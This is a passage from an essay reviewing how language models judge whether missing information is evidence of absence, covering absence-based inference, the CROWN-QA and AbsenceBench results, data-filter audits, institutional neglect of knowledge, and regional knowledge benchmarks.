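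In these scenarios, the students were told who was an expert, but a person consulting her own memory has to work out how much she knows. A second experiment tested whether people do this by counting the related things they can recall, and take a failure to recall one more as stronger evidence when the count is high. The students read about someone who remembered either two or five similar items but not the target. If people reasoned this way, ratings should have dropped more with five items, but they dropped 1.32 points with two and only 0.63 with five.

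Gentner and Collins rejected the account, but noted that the students were imagining someone else's memory and that a longer list may have made them think about birds rather than what the niece knew. The experiment did not establish how people estimate their own coverage. Counting would in any case mislead a language model about the medical uses of a plant well known only as a garden flower.

### "I would have heard about it by now"

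Most of what people know comes from others, so their coverage depends on other people's work as well as on their own memory. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg analysed the inference from not having heard something to its being false in a chapter called *If that were true I would have heard about it by now* (2011). In a later article in the Illinois Times, he recalls telling a friend that extreme poverty had fallen greatly around the world over two decades. The friend confidently denied it, reasoning that he would have heard. The same reasoning would work for a claim that the Eiffel Tower had collapsed, but it failed for poverty because the friend's news sources had given the decline little attention.

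Goldberg sets five conditions for knowing something from a lack of reports. *How Racial Injustice Undermines News Sources and News-Based Inferences*, an essay in *Episteme*, illustrates them with the example of Victoria, who works in Manhattan and overhears that Canada has declared war on the United States. She rejects the claim because no newspaper has reported it. The table also shows what each condition would require of a model that has no search tool and recalls no trial of the fever plant.

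| Condition | Victoria | The model |
|---|---|---|
| A source exists | Some newspaper reports on wars | Someone publishes on the region's remedies |
| Its coverage is reliable | The newspaper would find out and print the news | Those authors would find out about a trial and report it |
| Enough time has passed | About an hour | The report would have come out well before training ended |
| Silence | She has seen no report | The model recalls no trial |
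| Receptivity | A report would have reached her | The report would have been in the training text, and the model would have learned it and could recall it |

Even the silence condition is harder for a model to meet, because a model that looks for a trial may invent one. Victoria, by contrast, can reread the newspaper and confirm that it has no such story.

In Goldberg's account, Victoria's belief is justified only if she meets the five conditions and is also sensitive to the social arrangements that make news likely to reach her. The essay contrasts her with Jim, a white worker in Detroit in the mid-1980s. Jim hears that the police routinely stop Black drivers without cause, but he rejects the claim because he thinks the *Detroit Free Press* would have reported it. In the story the claim is true, and the essay attributes the lack of coverage to racial injustice. Jim reasons from silence just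 as Victoria does, but he lacks an accurate sense of what his newspaper leaves out.

In *The epistemology of absence-based inference*, Pedersen and Kallestrup (2013) describe the favourable case more formally as one where, for a high proportion of claims in some area, a person has evidence for a claim through her source if and only if the claim is true. They show that in such a case, a person who lacks enough evidence to justify believing a claim has enough evidence to justify believing that it is false. The slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is therefore wrong in Victoria's case, though it holds in Jim's.

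### Closed and open worlds

Computer scientists had to decide what a database should return when a fact is missing. In 1978 Raymond Reiter named one policy the closed-world assumption, under which any fact that the database does not contain or imply counts as false. For example, if an airline's timetable lists no flight from Oslo to Lima on Tuesday, there is none. Under the open-world assumption, a missing fact counts as unknown. This suits an encyclopedia, since a biography that mentions no children doesn't show that its subject had none.

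The closed-world assumption amounts to setting c to 1. A language model instead has to judge how complete its information is for each question. If it treated every missing fact as false, it would deny that anyone had studied the fever plant, and if it treated every missing fact as unknown, it couldn't rule out a Danish volcano.

### CROWN-QA

*When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) tested this judgement on documents. Its benchmark, CROWN-QA, released in August, contains questions about things that the supplied evidence never mentions. The right answer is "no" if the evidence is complete for everything the question covers, and "unknown" otherwise. For example, a question asks whether any paper at a conference had "calibrated retrieval" in its title, and none of the listed titles does. The answer is "no" if the list is the official index of the whole conference, but "unknown"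 if it is the first 20 results of a keyword search or a complete index of the main track only.

Most of the benchmark consists of 2,500 matched pairs built from invented records, such as student transcripts, grant rules and lists of medical contraindications. The two versions in each pair have the same question and facts, and differ only in the description of what the records cover. In half of the pairs, the version with an unknown answer has partial evidence. In the other half, its evidence is complete but for the wrong scope, like the main-track index.

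Min and colleagues count two kinds of error. Over-closure is answering "no" when the evidence doesn't cover the question, as Jim did. Under-closure is answering "unknown" when the evidence does cover it. A model that always answered "no" would have 100% over-closure and no under-closure.

They tested three fairly small models with seven prompts. The basic prompt only asked whether the absence justified a negative answer. Others stated the rule, and some of these also told the model to reason step by step, to choose "unknown" when in doubt, or to check a first answer. In the "certificate" prompts, the model described the scope of the question and the coverage of the evidence before judging whether the evidence covered the question. The table gives the error rates in per cent.

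| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B: over | Qwen3.5-9B: under | Claude Haiku 4.5: over | Claude Haiku 4.5: under | Gemma-4-12B: over | Gemma-4-12B: under |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 37.2 | 21.6 | 40.8 | 11.8 | 76.0 | 0.9 |
| Rule | 26.9 | 13.2 | 13.3 | 19.6 | 44.6 | 5.4 |
| Rule and reasoning | 27.9 | 4.4 | 12.4 | 7.8 | 24.8 | 4.9 |
| Rule and "unknown" if in doubt | 13.0 | 30.6 | 12.1 | 21.7 | 31.0 | 6.8 |
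| Rule and second check | 8.8 | 42.3 | 16.6 | 13.1 | 51.8 | 2.0 |
| Certificate | 20.4 | 14.0 | 13.3 | 11.0 | 55.6 | 1.9 |
| Certificate and reasoning | 24.6 | 4.0 | 17.6 | 6.6 | 40.3 | 1.6 |

With the basic prompt, all three models made more over-closure errors than under-closure errors. Qwen got both members of a pair right 43% of the time, Haiku 48% and Gemma 23%. Tossing a coin for each answer would give 25%. The best prompt for each model raised its score to between 71% and 80%.

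Min and colleagues conclude that prompting mostly shifts errors from one kind to the other. This fairly describes the instruction to choose "unknown" when in doubt, which reduced over-closure but increased under-closure in every model compared with the rule alone. It is too pessimistic about combining the rule with reasoning, which reduced both errors in Qwen and Haiku compared with the basic prompt. In Gemma, the same change cut over-closure by 51 points and raised under-closure by 4.

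No prompt fixed the models' failure on evidence that is partial but not explicitly described as partial. The benchmark describes coverage in four ways. It states it explicitly ("this is the complete list"), paraphrases it ("the official registry"), implies it through the type of source, or, in the adversarial version, mentions a complete source without establishing that the evidence shown is complete. The table gives the percentage of complete-and-partial pairs that each model got entirely right with the rule and reasoning.

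| How the text conveys coverage | Qwen3.5-9B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicitly | 94.9 | 100.0 | 99.4 |
| In a paraphrase | 97.1 | 99.4 | 99.4 |
| Implicitly | 8.7 | 15.1 | 6.4 |
| With a misleading mention of a complete source | 33.3 | 75.6 | 61.5 |

In one implicit pair, a conference's "master index" lists three paper titles, and a "highlights digest" lists the same three. The models usually answered "no" to both. With the rule and reasoning, they answered correctly for 92–99% of the complete sources but only 7–22% of the partial ones. With the basic prompt, Gemma never recognised an implicitly partial source. Qwen did best on these sources, at 58%, when it checked its first answer, but it then also rejected nearly half of the complete ones.

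In 45–72% of the wrong certificates, depending on the model, the first mistake was in the description of what the evidence covered. In about a quarter, the first mistake was about the scope of the question. The models therefore seem to have more trouble recognising that a digest is selective than applying the rule once they have. However, what the models wrote in the certificates may not reflect how they reached their answers.

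The same weakness appeared in 533 sets of questions about real documents. In the sets based on conference proceedings, Haiku, using the rule and reasoning, was right on 100% of the complete indexes, 98% of the indexes that were complete for only one of two collections, and 28% of the partial lists. Gemma's figures were 100%, 94% and 3%, and Qwen's were 89%, 100% and 67%. The models did much better on partial drug labels, which carry a notice that the highlights don't include all the information needed to use the drug. With the same prompt, they were right on 85–100% of these labels.

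Some of the labels are debatable. A "master index" may be incomplete, and Min and colleagues derived the right answers from how they built the examples, without measuring how people would respond. Treating coverage as strictly yes or no also discards information. If someone searched for the phrase "calibrated retrieval" and it appears in none of the first 20 results, c is probably high, and "probably not" would be a better answer than "unknown". Even with these two caveats, it is a mistake to treat a highlights digest as the full record. More importantly, none of the three models is among the strongest of 2026, so the error rates may not apply to those.

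### Noticing that something is missing

CROWN-QA examines what a model concludes from missing information, but the model first has to notice that something is missing. Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) found in *AbsenceBench* that this was surprisingly hard for the models of the time. They removed about a tenth of the lines from poems, number sequences and proposed software changes. They then gave each model both the original and the shortened version and asked it to list what was missing, which a simple program can do perfectly.

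Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning enabled had the best average F1 score of the 14 models, at 71.2%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 69.6% with reasoning, and GPT-4o scored 42.0%. When the researchers inserted foreign lines into the poems instead of removing lines, the three models they tested found nearly all the added lines. On average, those models' scores were 56.9% lower for omissions than for insertions.

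Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is attention, the mechanism a language model uses to draw on earlier parts of a text. A deleted line, unlike an inserted one, leaves no tokens to attend to. To test this, they marked each deletion with the words "missing line". Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score without reasoning rose from 66.9% to 83.3%, and Llama 4 Maverick's from 40.2% to 62.1%. The result fits the explanation but doesn't establish it, because the marker also makes the task easier by showing where to look.

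These scores are from early 2025 and don't show how current models would do on the same task. Models still struggled with a harder version of the problem in August 2026, when Fox, Markham and colleagues, in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested AI judges that check medical notes against transcripts of consultations. The researchers made pairs of notes that differed by a single error and measured how often a judge scored the flawed note below the intact one. Chance would give 50%. Across eight judge setups, the rate was 79–94% when the error was something added or altered, but only 50–63% when it was an omission. Doctors don't seem to share this weakness, since they caught omissions about as often as factual errors in a separate study that Fox and colleagues cite.

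Rewording the instructions and taking votes among judges did not help much. The model did better when it first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked whether each one was in the note. An automatic search for better prompts arrived at the same procedure. The procedure still detected only 37% of the notes with omissions, and it raised false alarms on 6% of the good ones.

The procedure replaces the question of what is missing with a series of checks for whether specific things are present. A model could do something similar with the fever plant by listing what it would expect to have seen if researchers had studied the plant, such as a chemical analysis, a safety report or a mention in a review of the region's remedies, and then trying to recall each one. But it would have to base that list only on its own idea of what the literature on a well-studied plant looks like, whereas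 the judge can make its list from a transcript.

### A document's coverage and the model's own

All of these tests put the evidence in the prompt, so they measure how well a model reasons about the coverage of a document it can read, not the coverage of its own training. A digest's title shows that it is selective, and a drug label may carry a notice, but what a model has learned about a region's plants comes with no such sign. A model could answer every CROWN-QA question correctly and still treat its own memory as complete. It could also fail the benchmark but be suitably cautious about what it remembers, if that caution came from an internal signal of unfamiliarity rather than from reasoning about sources.

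A model might estimate its own coverage from general knowledge, such as the fact that few journals cover the region, or from the internal traces of word frequency, if it can use them. Either estimate would have to be for the specific topic in question. A model could have coverage of 0.9 for how to grow the fever plant and 0.05 for its use as a medicine, and an average for "plants" would mislead it about both.

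Researchers could test this with a model whose training text is public, such as OLMo. They would collect true claims about several subjects from specialist archives. The share of claims the model can recall in each subject would measure its coverage of that subject. They would then mix the claims it can't recall with false ones and ask it how likely each is to be true. If the model can estimate its own coverage, it would give low probabilities in subjects where it has learned nearly everything and stay close to the starting probability where it has learned little.

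The model might still do this by judging how obscure a subject sounds. To rule that out, the researchers could train a copy of the model on the complete archive for one obscure subject, then ask both the original and the copy about claims that the archive doesn't contain. Both would get the same questions, but the copy would have much better coverage of the subject. It should therefore find those claims less likely than the original does, even though neither has seen any text about them.

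## Sparse knowledge from neglect and sparse knowledge from absence

A model might correctly estimate that it has learned very little about the medicinal plants of one region. That estimate is a reason not to infer much from having seen no trial of a plant used there for fever, but it doesn't explain why the model has seen none. The cause could be institutional neglect, where the bodies that fund, publish, archive or select knowledge gave the subject little attention. It could also be genuine absence, where there is little to find, as adequate inquiry has shown or would show. A health ministry with enough money for one trial would want to know which explanation is right.

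### Where knowledge goes missing

Knowledge can go missing at several stages before a model answers a question. The table uses the fever plant as an example.

| Stage | Example | Is it institutional neglect? |
|---|---|---|
| There is nothing to find | The plant doesn't lower fever | No |
| Nobody investigated | No researcher ever tested the plant | Often, but not if there was no reason to test it or no practical way to |
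| Nobody published or digitised the findings | The only trial report sits in a hospital's filing cabinet | Usually |
| A filter removed the text | A developer's software rejected the page that described the trial | Yes, if the developer never checked what the filter was removing |
| The model didn't learn the text | The trial appeared in one article among billions of pages | No, although earlier neglect may be why there was only one article |

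A plant that nobody has tested may also be useless. Neglect explains why nobody knows whether it works, but it isn't evidence that it does.

Researchers can leave a question unstudied for reasons unrelated to its importance. *From invited to uninvited participation (and back?)*, an article on public involvement in technology policy, mentions low profits and high costs as such reasons. Its example is rare diseases, which mainstream medicine and drug companies neglected for a long time until patients' associations drew attention to them.

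Failure to digitise is easiest to see with languages. *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* (Khanna and Li, 2025) points out that Javanese has more than 69 million speakers but hardly any presence on the platforms that supply training text, while Icelandic, with about 320,000 speakers, has a disproportionately large one. The paper scored 7,613 languages on offline strength and digital presence, and found that 27% were strong offline but nearly invisible online. It describes these as languages with millions of speakers, but only a few hundred languages have even one million, so the description can't be true of most of them and the 27% figure is less convincing than the comparison of Javanese with Icelandic.

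*Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) reviews research on facts that seldom appear in training text and describes technical reasons why models may fail to learn or produce them. Such facts fade between exposures during training. The software that divides text into tokens also tends to break rare names into many fragments, which makes them harder to learn. Even when a model has learned a fact, the usual settings for generating text can hold it back because they discard improbable words. These problems aren't themselves neglect, but they most affect subjects that earlier neglect has made rare.

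The stage at which the knowledge went missing affects what a user can do about it. A web search may find an article that a filter removed from the training data or that the model failed to learn, but a user who needs a report kept only in a hospital's filing cabinet would have to write to the hospital.

### What filters remove

Developers usually filter web text before training to remove pornography, abuse and low-quality pages. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (June 2026) audited four filters. Two are word lists, one of slurs and one of sexual terms, and two are classifiers that score how abusive a text is. The researchers applied the filters to sentences from about 100,000 English web documents. Among the 72,659 sentences that at least one filter flagged, they compared those that mentioned different groups of people.

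The list of sexual terms accounted for most of the differences. It flagged 77% of the sentences mentioning transgender people, compared with 49% of those mentioning cisgender people. It flagged 61% of the sentences about women, compared with 47% of those about men. It also flagged 99% of the sentences about Central Americans, while one classifier flagged 8% of those sentences and the other less than 1%. The slur list flagged slightly fewer sentences about transgender people than about cisgender people.

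All these percentages are shares of sentences that at least one filter had already flagged, so they mainly show which filter did the flagging. To estimate how much a model loses, one would need the share of all mentions of a group that the filters would remove, which these percentages don't measure. The figure for Central Americans may also depend on a few websites, because fewer than 10,000 sentences in the whole audit mentioned any world region.

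Two linguistics students then read 500 sentences and decided which to remove. They would have kept 88.5% of the sentences the filters flagged. That figure doesn't apply to flagged text in general, because the sample deliberately included many sentences on which the automatic systems disagreed. But some of the filters' mistakes were clear. One classifier flagged a description of how to examine a wart by scraping off a little rough skin, and an annotator objected that removing it would deprive people with the condition of health information.

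The filter removed information about warts because no one was paying attention to the subject, not because anyone at a technology company had decided it was worthless, so careless filtering counts as institutional neglect. A filter could also remove the only page about the fever plant if that page listed remedies for sexual complaints. The audit shows that filters make such mistakes, but not that these mistakes explain much of what models don't know.

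### How people come not to know things

Historians, sociologists and philosophers have mostly studied the earlier stages, before any text reaches a developer. In *Agnotology*, Proctor and Schiebinger (2008) introduced that name for the study of ignorance and its causes. In the opening chapter, Proctor distinguishes ignorance that research hasn't reached yet, ignorance that results from choosing what to study or preserve, and ignorance that someone creates on purpose.

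Institutional neglect mostly belongs to the middle kind, and one of the book's examples is similar to the fever plant. European colonisers brought home cinchona bark, the source of quinine, because it treated malaria, but not the knowledge that the peacock flower could end pregnancies, although the naturalist Maria Sibylla Merian had described this use. European governments wanted larger populations and new territories, and quinine helped with both. Proctor suspects that Europeans may never have decided to ignore the flower. He adds that once people have stopped knowing something, it can stay unknown without further effort.

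Tuana's *Coming to Understand* (2004) distinguishes knowledge lost only among some groups from knowledge that has vanished completely or was never produced. One example of the first is how to turn a breech (bottom-first) baby. She writes that obstetricians in the United States lost this skill when hospitals switched to Caesareans, partly for business reasons and from fear of lawsuits, while midwives and many doctors abroad kept it. A model trained mainly on American textbooks might treat the skill as nonexistent. Tuana's later essay, *The Speculum of Ignorance* (2006), uses the women's health movement to catalogue types of ignorance and argues that such movements can help scholars learn to identify them.

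Frickel, Gibbon and colleagues (2010), in *Undone Science*, define undone science as research that goes unfunded, unfinished or ignored although social movements or other citizens' groups often consider it worth doing. They distinguish it from undoable science. For example, regulators in the United States and Canada assess chlorinated chemicals one at a time, but critics argue that no programme could ever test all the tens or even hundreds of thousands of these substances and their by-products, however much attention it received.

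People may also know things that no one in authority has recorded. The philosopher Miranda Fricker calls it testimonial injustice when people disbelieve a speaker because of prejudice against her group. *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* (Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed, 2024) illustrates this with Flint, Michigan, where residents complained of discoloured, foul-smelling tap water after the city changed its supply. Officials dismissed them until academic researchers found high levels of lead. Someone relying only on official documents from before that discovery would have concluded that there was little to find.

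Fricker's other concept is hermeneutical injustice, in which people can't make an experience understood because their society lacks the concepts for it. Suppose the villagers who use the fever plant distinguish three kinds of fever and take the plant for only one of them. If the local clinic's forms have a single box for "fever", its records will mix all three. A trial based on those records could find no effect even if the villagers are right.

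Kay and colleagues extend the idea to AI with the term generative hermeneutical ignorance, in which a system erases or misrepresents marginalised groups because it lacks the cultural understanding to interpret their experience. They cite images from the program Midjourney in which Native Americans and Japanese warriors pose for group photographs with broad, modern American smiles. This is one set of pictures that a blogger discussed, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. But it illustrates why sparse knowledge can be hard to detect from a model's output. Where the system knew little about facial expressions in other cultures, it used those of a culture it knew better, so the pictures have no visible gaps. A chatbot might likewise describe the fever plant fluently by borrowing from European herbal medicine.

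### Why the amount of text doesn't settle it

There is a simple argument that a model can't tell whether it knows little about a subject because people neglected it or because there was little to find. Without a search tool, the model's evidence about the world is the text it learned from. Both kinds of subject may leave very little text, and if they leave the same amount, the model can't use that amount to tell them apart.

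Two diseases might each have 12 papers. For the first, researchers ran large trials of the six most plausible drugs and published two papers on each. None of the drugs helped, and the researchers stopped because they had run out of candidates. For the second, each paper describes a single patient, and nobody has tested any treatment. Users who ask about either disease should learn whether the likely drugs failed or nobody has tested any. A model that relied on the number of papers would answer in both cases that there is "little evidence" for any treatment.

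A model couldn't tell the two diseases apart by counting papers, but if it had learned what the papers report, it could give each user the right answer. The argument is stronger if the model has learned only the diseases' names and a few symptoms, which is fairly likely for text this rare. It is strongest if the researchers who tested the six drugs never published their results, because then neither disease has any papers on treatment, and even a person who had read everything in print couldn't tell them apart.

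Even in that case, a model may have some grounds for an opinion. Let "absence" mean here that researchers looked and found nothing. By Bayes' rule,

P(neglect | text) / P(absence | text) = [P(neglect) / P(absence)] × [P(text | neglect) / P(text | absence)]

If the text is equally probable either way, the last ratio is 1 and the model keeps its prior odds, which may not be even. For example, if the second disease mainly affects poor farm workers, and the model has learned that funders rarely pay for research on their illnesses, it could rate neglect as more likely without having read anything about treatments for this disease.

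However, this reasoning can only help a model judge whether anyone looked, not what they would have found.

### The marks that neglect leaves

There are often signs that a subject has been neglected. Patients ask questions that nobody answers, reviewers call for studies, and closely related subjects have been written about extensively. Such signs can change the last ratio in the formula.

Suppose calls for research on treatments appear for 40% of neglected diseases but only 10% of those that researchers have investigated without success. If a model starts with even odds between the two, finding such a call raises the probability of neglect to 80%. Finding none lowers it only to 40%, because most neglected diseases have no such calls either.

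Calls for research are not always sincere. From the 1950s, as evidence grew that smoking caused cancer, tobacco companies demanded "more research" to keep the question open. Galison and Proctor describe this as an effective form of denial, because the companies could claim to act in the name of science. If such calls also appeared for 30% of well-investigated subjects, finding one would raise the probability of neglect from 50% to only 57%. Many ordinary papers also end by recommending further work. A model should therefore give more weight to a specific complaint, such as that no trial has included children, than to a general one.

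Comparing a sparsely documented subject with a closely related one can give better evidence of why the record is sparse. Tuana found that anatomy books from the 1940s to the 1970s often left the clitoris out of cross-sections of the female body, while drawings of the penis were becoming more complex. In one 1966 textbook she cites, the same authors, using the same methods, drew the penis in detail and omitted the clitoris, so it is hard to believe that they left it out because there was nothing to see.

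A neglected question and a well-studied one may also concern the same subject. *Symposium*, a discussion of ignorance in reproductive medicine, notes that research on a technology's risks may be missing while industry pays for much research that supports its safety. A model that judged only by the amount of text about the technology would conclude that it was well researched.

Another method is to compare the amount of text with an independent measure of the subject's size. Khanna and Li do this by subtracting a language's offline strength from its digital presence. Javanese has so many speakers that the shortage of Javanese text clearly isn't due to a lack of people with something to write. One could similarly compare the number of papers on a disease with the number of patients, where patient counts exist.

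But the most severe neglect may leave no written trace, because scientists who privately decide against an experiment don't publish that decision. Frickel and colleagues observe that important undone science can go unstated until someone challenges the mainstream of a field. In one of their studies, based on interviews with 41 researchers at leading American universities, some researchers had avoided certain topics after seeing what had happened to colleagues. Specialists in addiction, for example, wanted to study whether alcoholics could learn to drink in moderation, but they regarded the idea as politically taboo in the United States.

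Hermeneutical injustice can hide a gap even more thoroughly. If the medical literature has no name for the villagers' third kind of fever, nobody can point out in that literature that the fever lacks a treatment. The examples scholars use are also biased toward neglect that someone noticed. Historians know about the peacock flower because Merian wrote about it, and about the missing anatomy because women's health activists drew it in. Nobody can list the cases that no one noticed, so we don't know what share of neglect leaves evidence.

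This is a good reason not to infer from an absence of complaints that a subject has had enough attention. It is a weaker reason to give up on the marks, since a model would still learn something from finding a well-covered related subject or a question that hundreds of patients have asked without getting an answer. A model should treat the marks like a medical test that misses many cases but seldom gives a false positive, though a product's promoters can cause false positives deliberately.

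### Knowing about neglect and applying it

A model could know a lot about neglect and still fail to recognize it in its own answers. It might give a good list of the areas of medicine that receive too little research, because many authors have written such lists. If a user then asked about the fever plant, the model might answer that "there is no evidence that it works" without mentioning that the plant belongs to one of the areas it just listed.

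To connect the two, the model would first have to notice that its own information about the plant is thin, which is monitoring. It would then have to recognise that the question concerns, say, the traditional medicine of a poorly funded region, although the user mentioned only a plant and a fever. Finally, it would have to let this change its answer, which is control. It might say, "I don't know of any trials, but few researchers have worked on this region's remedies, so that tells you little." Of all this, only the knowledge that the region is neglected can come directly from reading about neglect.

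People have the same difficulty. A doctor may lecture on how medicine overlooked women's pain and, the next morning, tell a patient that her symptoms are probably nothing because the textbook doesn't mention them. The doctor remembers the lecture, but it didn't occur to her that her own textbook was an example of the neglect she had described.

A model could also be too quick to attribute thin knowledge to neglect. Researchers may have neglected most of a region's plants but tested one of them in three good trials, and the model might still cite neglect out of habit when asked about that plant. It knows why its information is limited only if its explanation varies with the history of the particular subject.

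### Genes that few people study

Human genes are a hard case because the neglect began for sensible reasons. In *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored*, Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues (2018) found that a small set of chemical, physical and biological properties largely explained why biologists concentrate on a minority of genes. Together with what biologists knew about related genes in laboratory organisms, these properties predicted how many papers a human gene had, when the first one appeared and how much funding the gene received from the US National Institutes of Health.

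Some of these properties made a gene easier to study with the techniques of earlier decades. A biologist in the 1980s had good reason to start with a gene whose product was abundant and easy to isolate. Later researchers had better tools, but by then that gene had many papers about it and was familiar to reviewers, so other genes could stay obscure without anyone judging them unimportant.

Suppose a user asks what one of the obscure genes does, and the model has learned only its name and location. Answering "It has no known function" would be accurate, but the user might think biologists had looked for a function and not found one. The number of papers is poor evidence for that, since it partly reflects how convenient the gene was to study. The lack of attention from funders and journals still counts as institutional neglect, even though nobody acted from prejudice or bad faith.

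Some of the marks of neglect work well for human genes. Biologists have a nearly complete list of these genes, so they can see which ones lack papers. No such list exists for folk remedies. Genetic surveys can also link a gene to a disease before anyone has studied it closely. But comparing a gene with its close relatives could mislead. Human genes tend to get more attention when related genes in laboratory organisms are well understood, so a gene whose relatives are also obscure is more likely to be overlooked. The comparison may therefore miss the most neglected genes.

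### Remedies that failed their tests

The mistake with a discredited remedy is to attribute the shortage of favourable evidence to neglect by researchers. Laetrile, a compound related to one found in apricot kernels, became popular as a cancer treatment in the United States in the 1970s. Its promoters alleged that doctors and drug companies were suppressing it. Charles Moertel and colleagues then tested it in 178 patients and reported in 1982 that it brought no substantial benefit and that some patients showed signs of cyanide poisoning.

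A model that learned to recognise neglect by its marks might be badly wrong about a remedy like this. The marks are all present, since promoters call for research, patients ask questions, and much has been written about a related subject, conventional cancer drugs. Some of this text was written to make the remedy look neglected. Data & Society's *Making Sense of Data Voids* describes how supplement sellers and conspiracy theorists targeted search terms with little material and built networks of pages around them. A developer who trained a model to mention neglect whenever it found complaints of neglect would give these people another way to advertise.

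Scholarship on ignorance offers models no simple way to tell true allegations of suppression from false ones. Proctor admits that the idea of deliberately created ignorance "easily lends itself to paranoia". But a model can't reject every such allegation, because some are true. Tobacco companies did work to keep the public in doubt, and one of them wrote "Doubt is our product" in an internal memo dated 1969.

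Evidence about particular stages distinguishes the cases. Someone who alleges suppression is claiming that somebody hid a result or prevented a study, which is a stronger claim than that the subject received little attention. Such acts may leave memos, witnesses or registered trials that never reported results. In the tobacco case, investigators found the documents, and independent studies also indicated that smoking was harmful. For laetrile, a published trial had a negative result. To reply well, a model would have to recall or find that trial before considering why the remedy has so little support.

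The order matters because it is easy to explain why evidence is missing once one assumes that it is. If the model doesn't know of any trial, it should say so and suggest searching for one. It shouldn't attribute the gap to neglect merely because the remedy is traditional, unpatented or unpopular with doctors. These facts make it more likely that nobody has tested the remedy, but they are also true of many remedies that researchers have tested and found useless.

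### Neglected by whose standard

Some people will object that calling a subject neglected is a complaint rather than an observation, because it seems to imply that someone ought to have studied it. Researchers can't study everything, and nobody says botanists have neglected to count the leaves on each tree in Denmark. A language model also has no special authority on what people ought to study.

Vogt and Haas raise a similar issue about ignorance in *Ignorance and Investigation*. They distinguish a mere absence of knowledge from a privation, the lack of something that would ordinarily be there, such as sight in a blind person. They argue that ignorance is not always a privation, because otherwise omniscience would be the normal condition. On their view, we can say that nobody knows whether the plant works without implying that anybody should.

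Frickel and colleagues describe a marginal group of British breast cancer activists who regarded the environmental causes of the disease as undone science. Most of the movement, along with the leading cancer researchers, gave the subject low priority. Both sides could agree on how few studies there were and still disagree about whether that was a problem.

Researchers who study AI systems face the objection too. Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP*, argue that showing a system has erased something requires describing a better alternative and explaining why it is better. They criticise an earlier measure that compared a country's share of a model's completions of "I am from" with its share of the world's English speakers. It isn't clear why the model's output should match that share rather than, for example, the country's share of the model's users.

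The objection is right about the complaint, but much of what a user needs to know is the cause. Knowledge of the fever plant may be sparse because nobody tested it, or because several groups tested it and found nothing worth pursuing. Either explanation can be true whether or not anyone had a duty to run a trial. A model can also make comparisons without passing judgement, as long as it states the standard it is using. It might report that one disease has a tenth as many trials as another with the same number of patients, and let the user decide whether that is unfair.

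Genuine absence requires that adequate inquiry has found little or would find little, and deciding what is adequate again involves values. A trial with 20 patients will probably miss a modest benefit that a trial with 2,000 would detect, and how small a benefit is worth detecting depends on what people care about. The villagers could add that no trial is adequate if it treats their three fevers as one. A model can't settle such disputes by itself, but it can make them visible by reporting that there were two trials with 40 patients in total, and that neither recorded which kind of fever the patients had.

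## How models handle neglected subjects

A model that gives a wrong answer about the fever plant lacks knowledge. It is aware of the gap if it can tell that it has little information about the plant, and aware of the gap's cause if it can also tell that nobody has tested the plant. Most research on neglected regions and subjects has measured only what models know.

### What models know about regions

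In *INCLUDE-2.0*, Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026) collected more than 220,000 multiple-choice questions in 91 languages, largely from school, university and licensing exams in 86 countries. They distinguished widely documented facts about a region, such as its major wars, from local knowledge that people record mainly in their own language or in specialised sources, such as the details of a regional dance. Four commercial models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, were on average 14.5 percentage points less accurate on the local questions. The most accurate of the four, Gemini 3.5 Flash, scored 86.4% on the widely documented facts and 75.2% on the local questions. Guessing among the four options would give 25%.

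Poor command of the local languages is unlikely to explain the difference, because the gap for these four models widened to about 21 points when the researchers translated the questions into English. But part of the gap may come from how the questions were sorted. GPT-5.5 sorted them by judging whether English reference works covered each fact. If it tended to label facts it didn't know as local, the sorting itself would make the local category harder for similar models. Its labels matched those of human annotators for 76% of a sample.

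Romanou and colleagues also looked for facts that models in general lack. They call a regional question "knowledge-dark" if 23 models together did no better than chance on it both in the original language and in English. Overall, 13.6% of the regional questions were knowledge-dark, compared with 34.2% of the 5,708 from Ghana and 30.0% of the 8,406 from Nigeria. They warn against using the benchmark to compare countries, because the exams differ in subject and difficulty. Many of the 23 models are small, so a leading model may be able to answer some of these questions.

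On about half of the dark questions from Ghana and Nigeria, the models did significantly worse than chance, which means that many of them chose the same wrong option. They may have applied a fact about a better-documented place, or the exam's answer key may be wrong. If the models have learned a wrong answer, they are probably less likely to notice the gap in their knowledge than if they had no information at all.

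Since the questions come from exams, somebody must have known the answers and expected students to know them. The knowledge needed for the dark questions therefore exists, unless the answer key is wrong. This makes the questions useful for studying how a community's knowledge fails to reach a model. But the models had to pick an option, so the results show only what they know. Researchers could test whether models recognize the gaps in their knowledge by asking the same questions in open form and accepting "I don't know".

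Models can also leave out things they know. In *Insidious by Design*, McKenna and Tshuma (2026) asked four chatbots questions such as "How can African countries achieve development?" The answers hardly drew on African thinkers, although McKenna and Tshuma note that language models can write about these thinkers when asked. The study is small, with four questions on development, and it measures what the answers omit. Testing awareness would have required asking the chatbots whose ideas were missing and why.

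### What a refusal shows

In a two-day pilot study reported in *Global AI Bias Audit for Technical Governance*, Hung (2026) asked Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, for eight statistics about AI, such as the number of AI patents granted, in each of 213 countries and territories. In 44.0% of its 1,704 replies, the model declined or reported that no data existed. In 11.4% it gave a figure, which Hung did not check, and nearly all the other replies were general remarks. Hung reports that the refusals were concentrated in poorer regions. Of the 30 countries and territories with the most refusals, ten are in sub-Saharan Africa and eight are in Latin America and the Caribbean.

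The pattern is weaker than this suggests. The 30 also include Bermuda and the Cayman Islands, which are rich, while the 20 places for which the model gave figures most often include Laos and Madagascar. Angola is on both lists, which can happen because general remarks count as neither a figure nor a refusal. With only eight questions per country, one or two replies can change a ranking.

A more serious problem is that Hung asked for figures from 2025, which a model released in 2024 could not have learned, so refusing was the right response for every country. Frequent refusals for a country may show only that the model was less inclined to invent a figure there, so they are not evidence that it knew less about that country.

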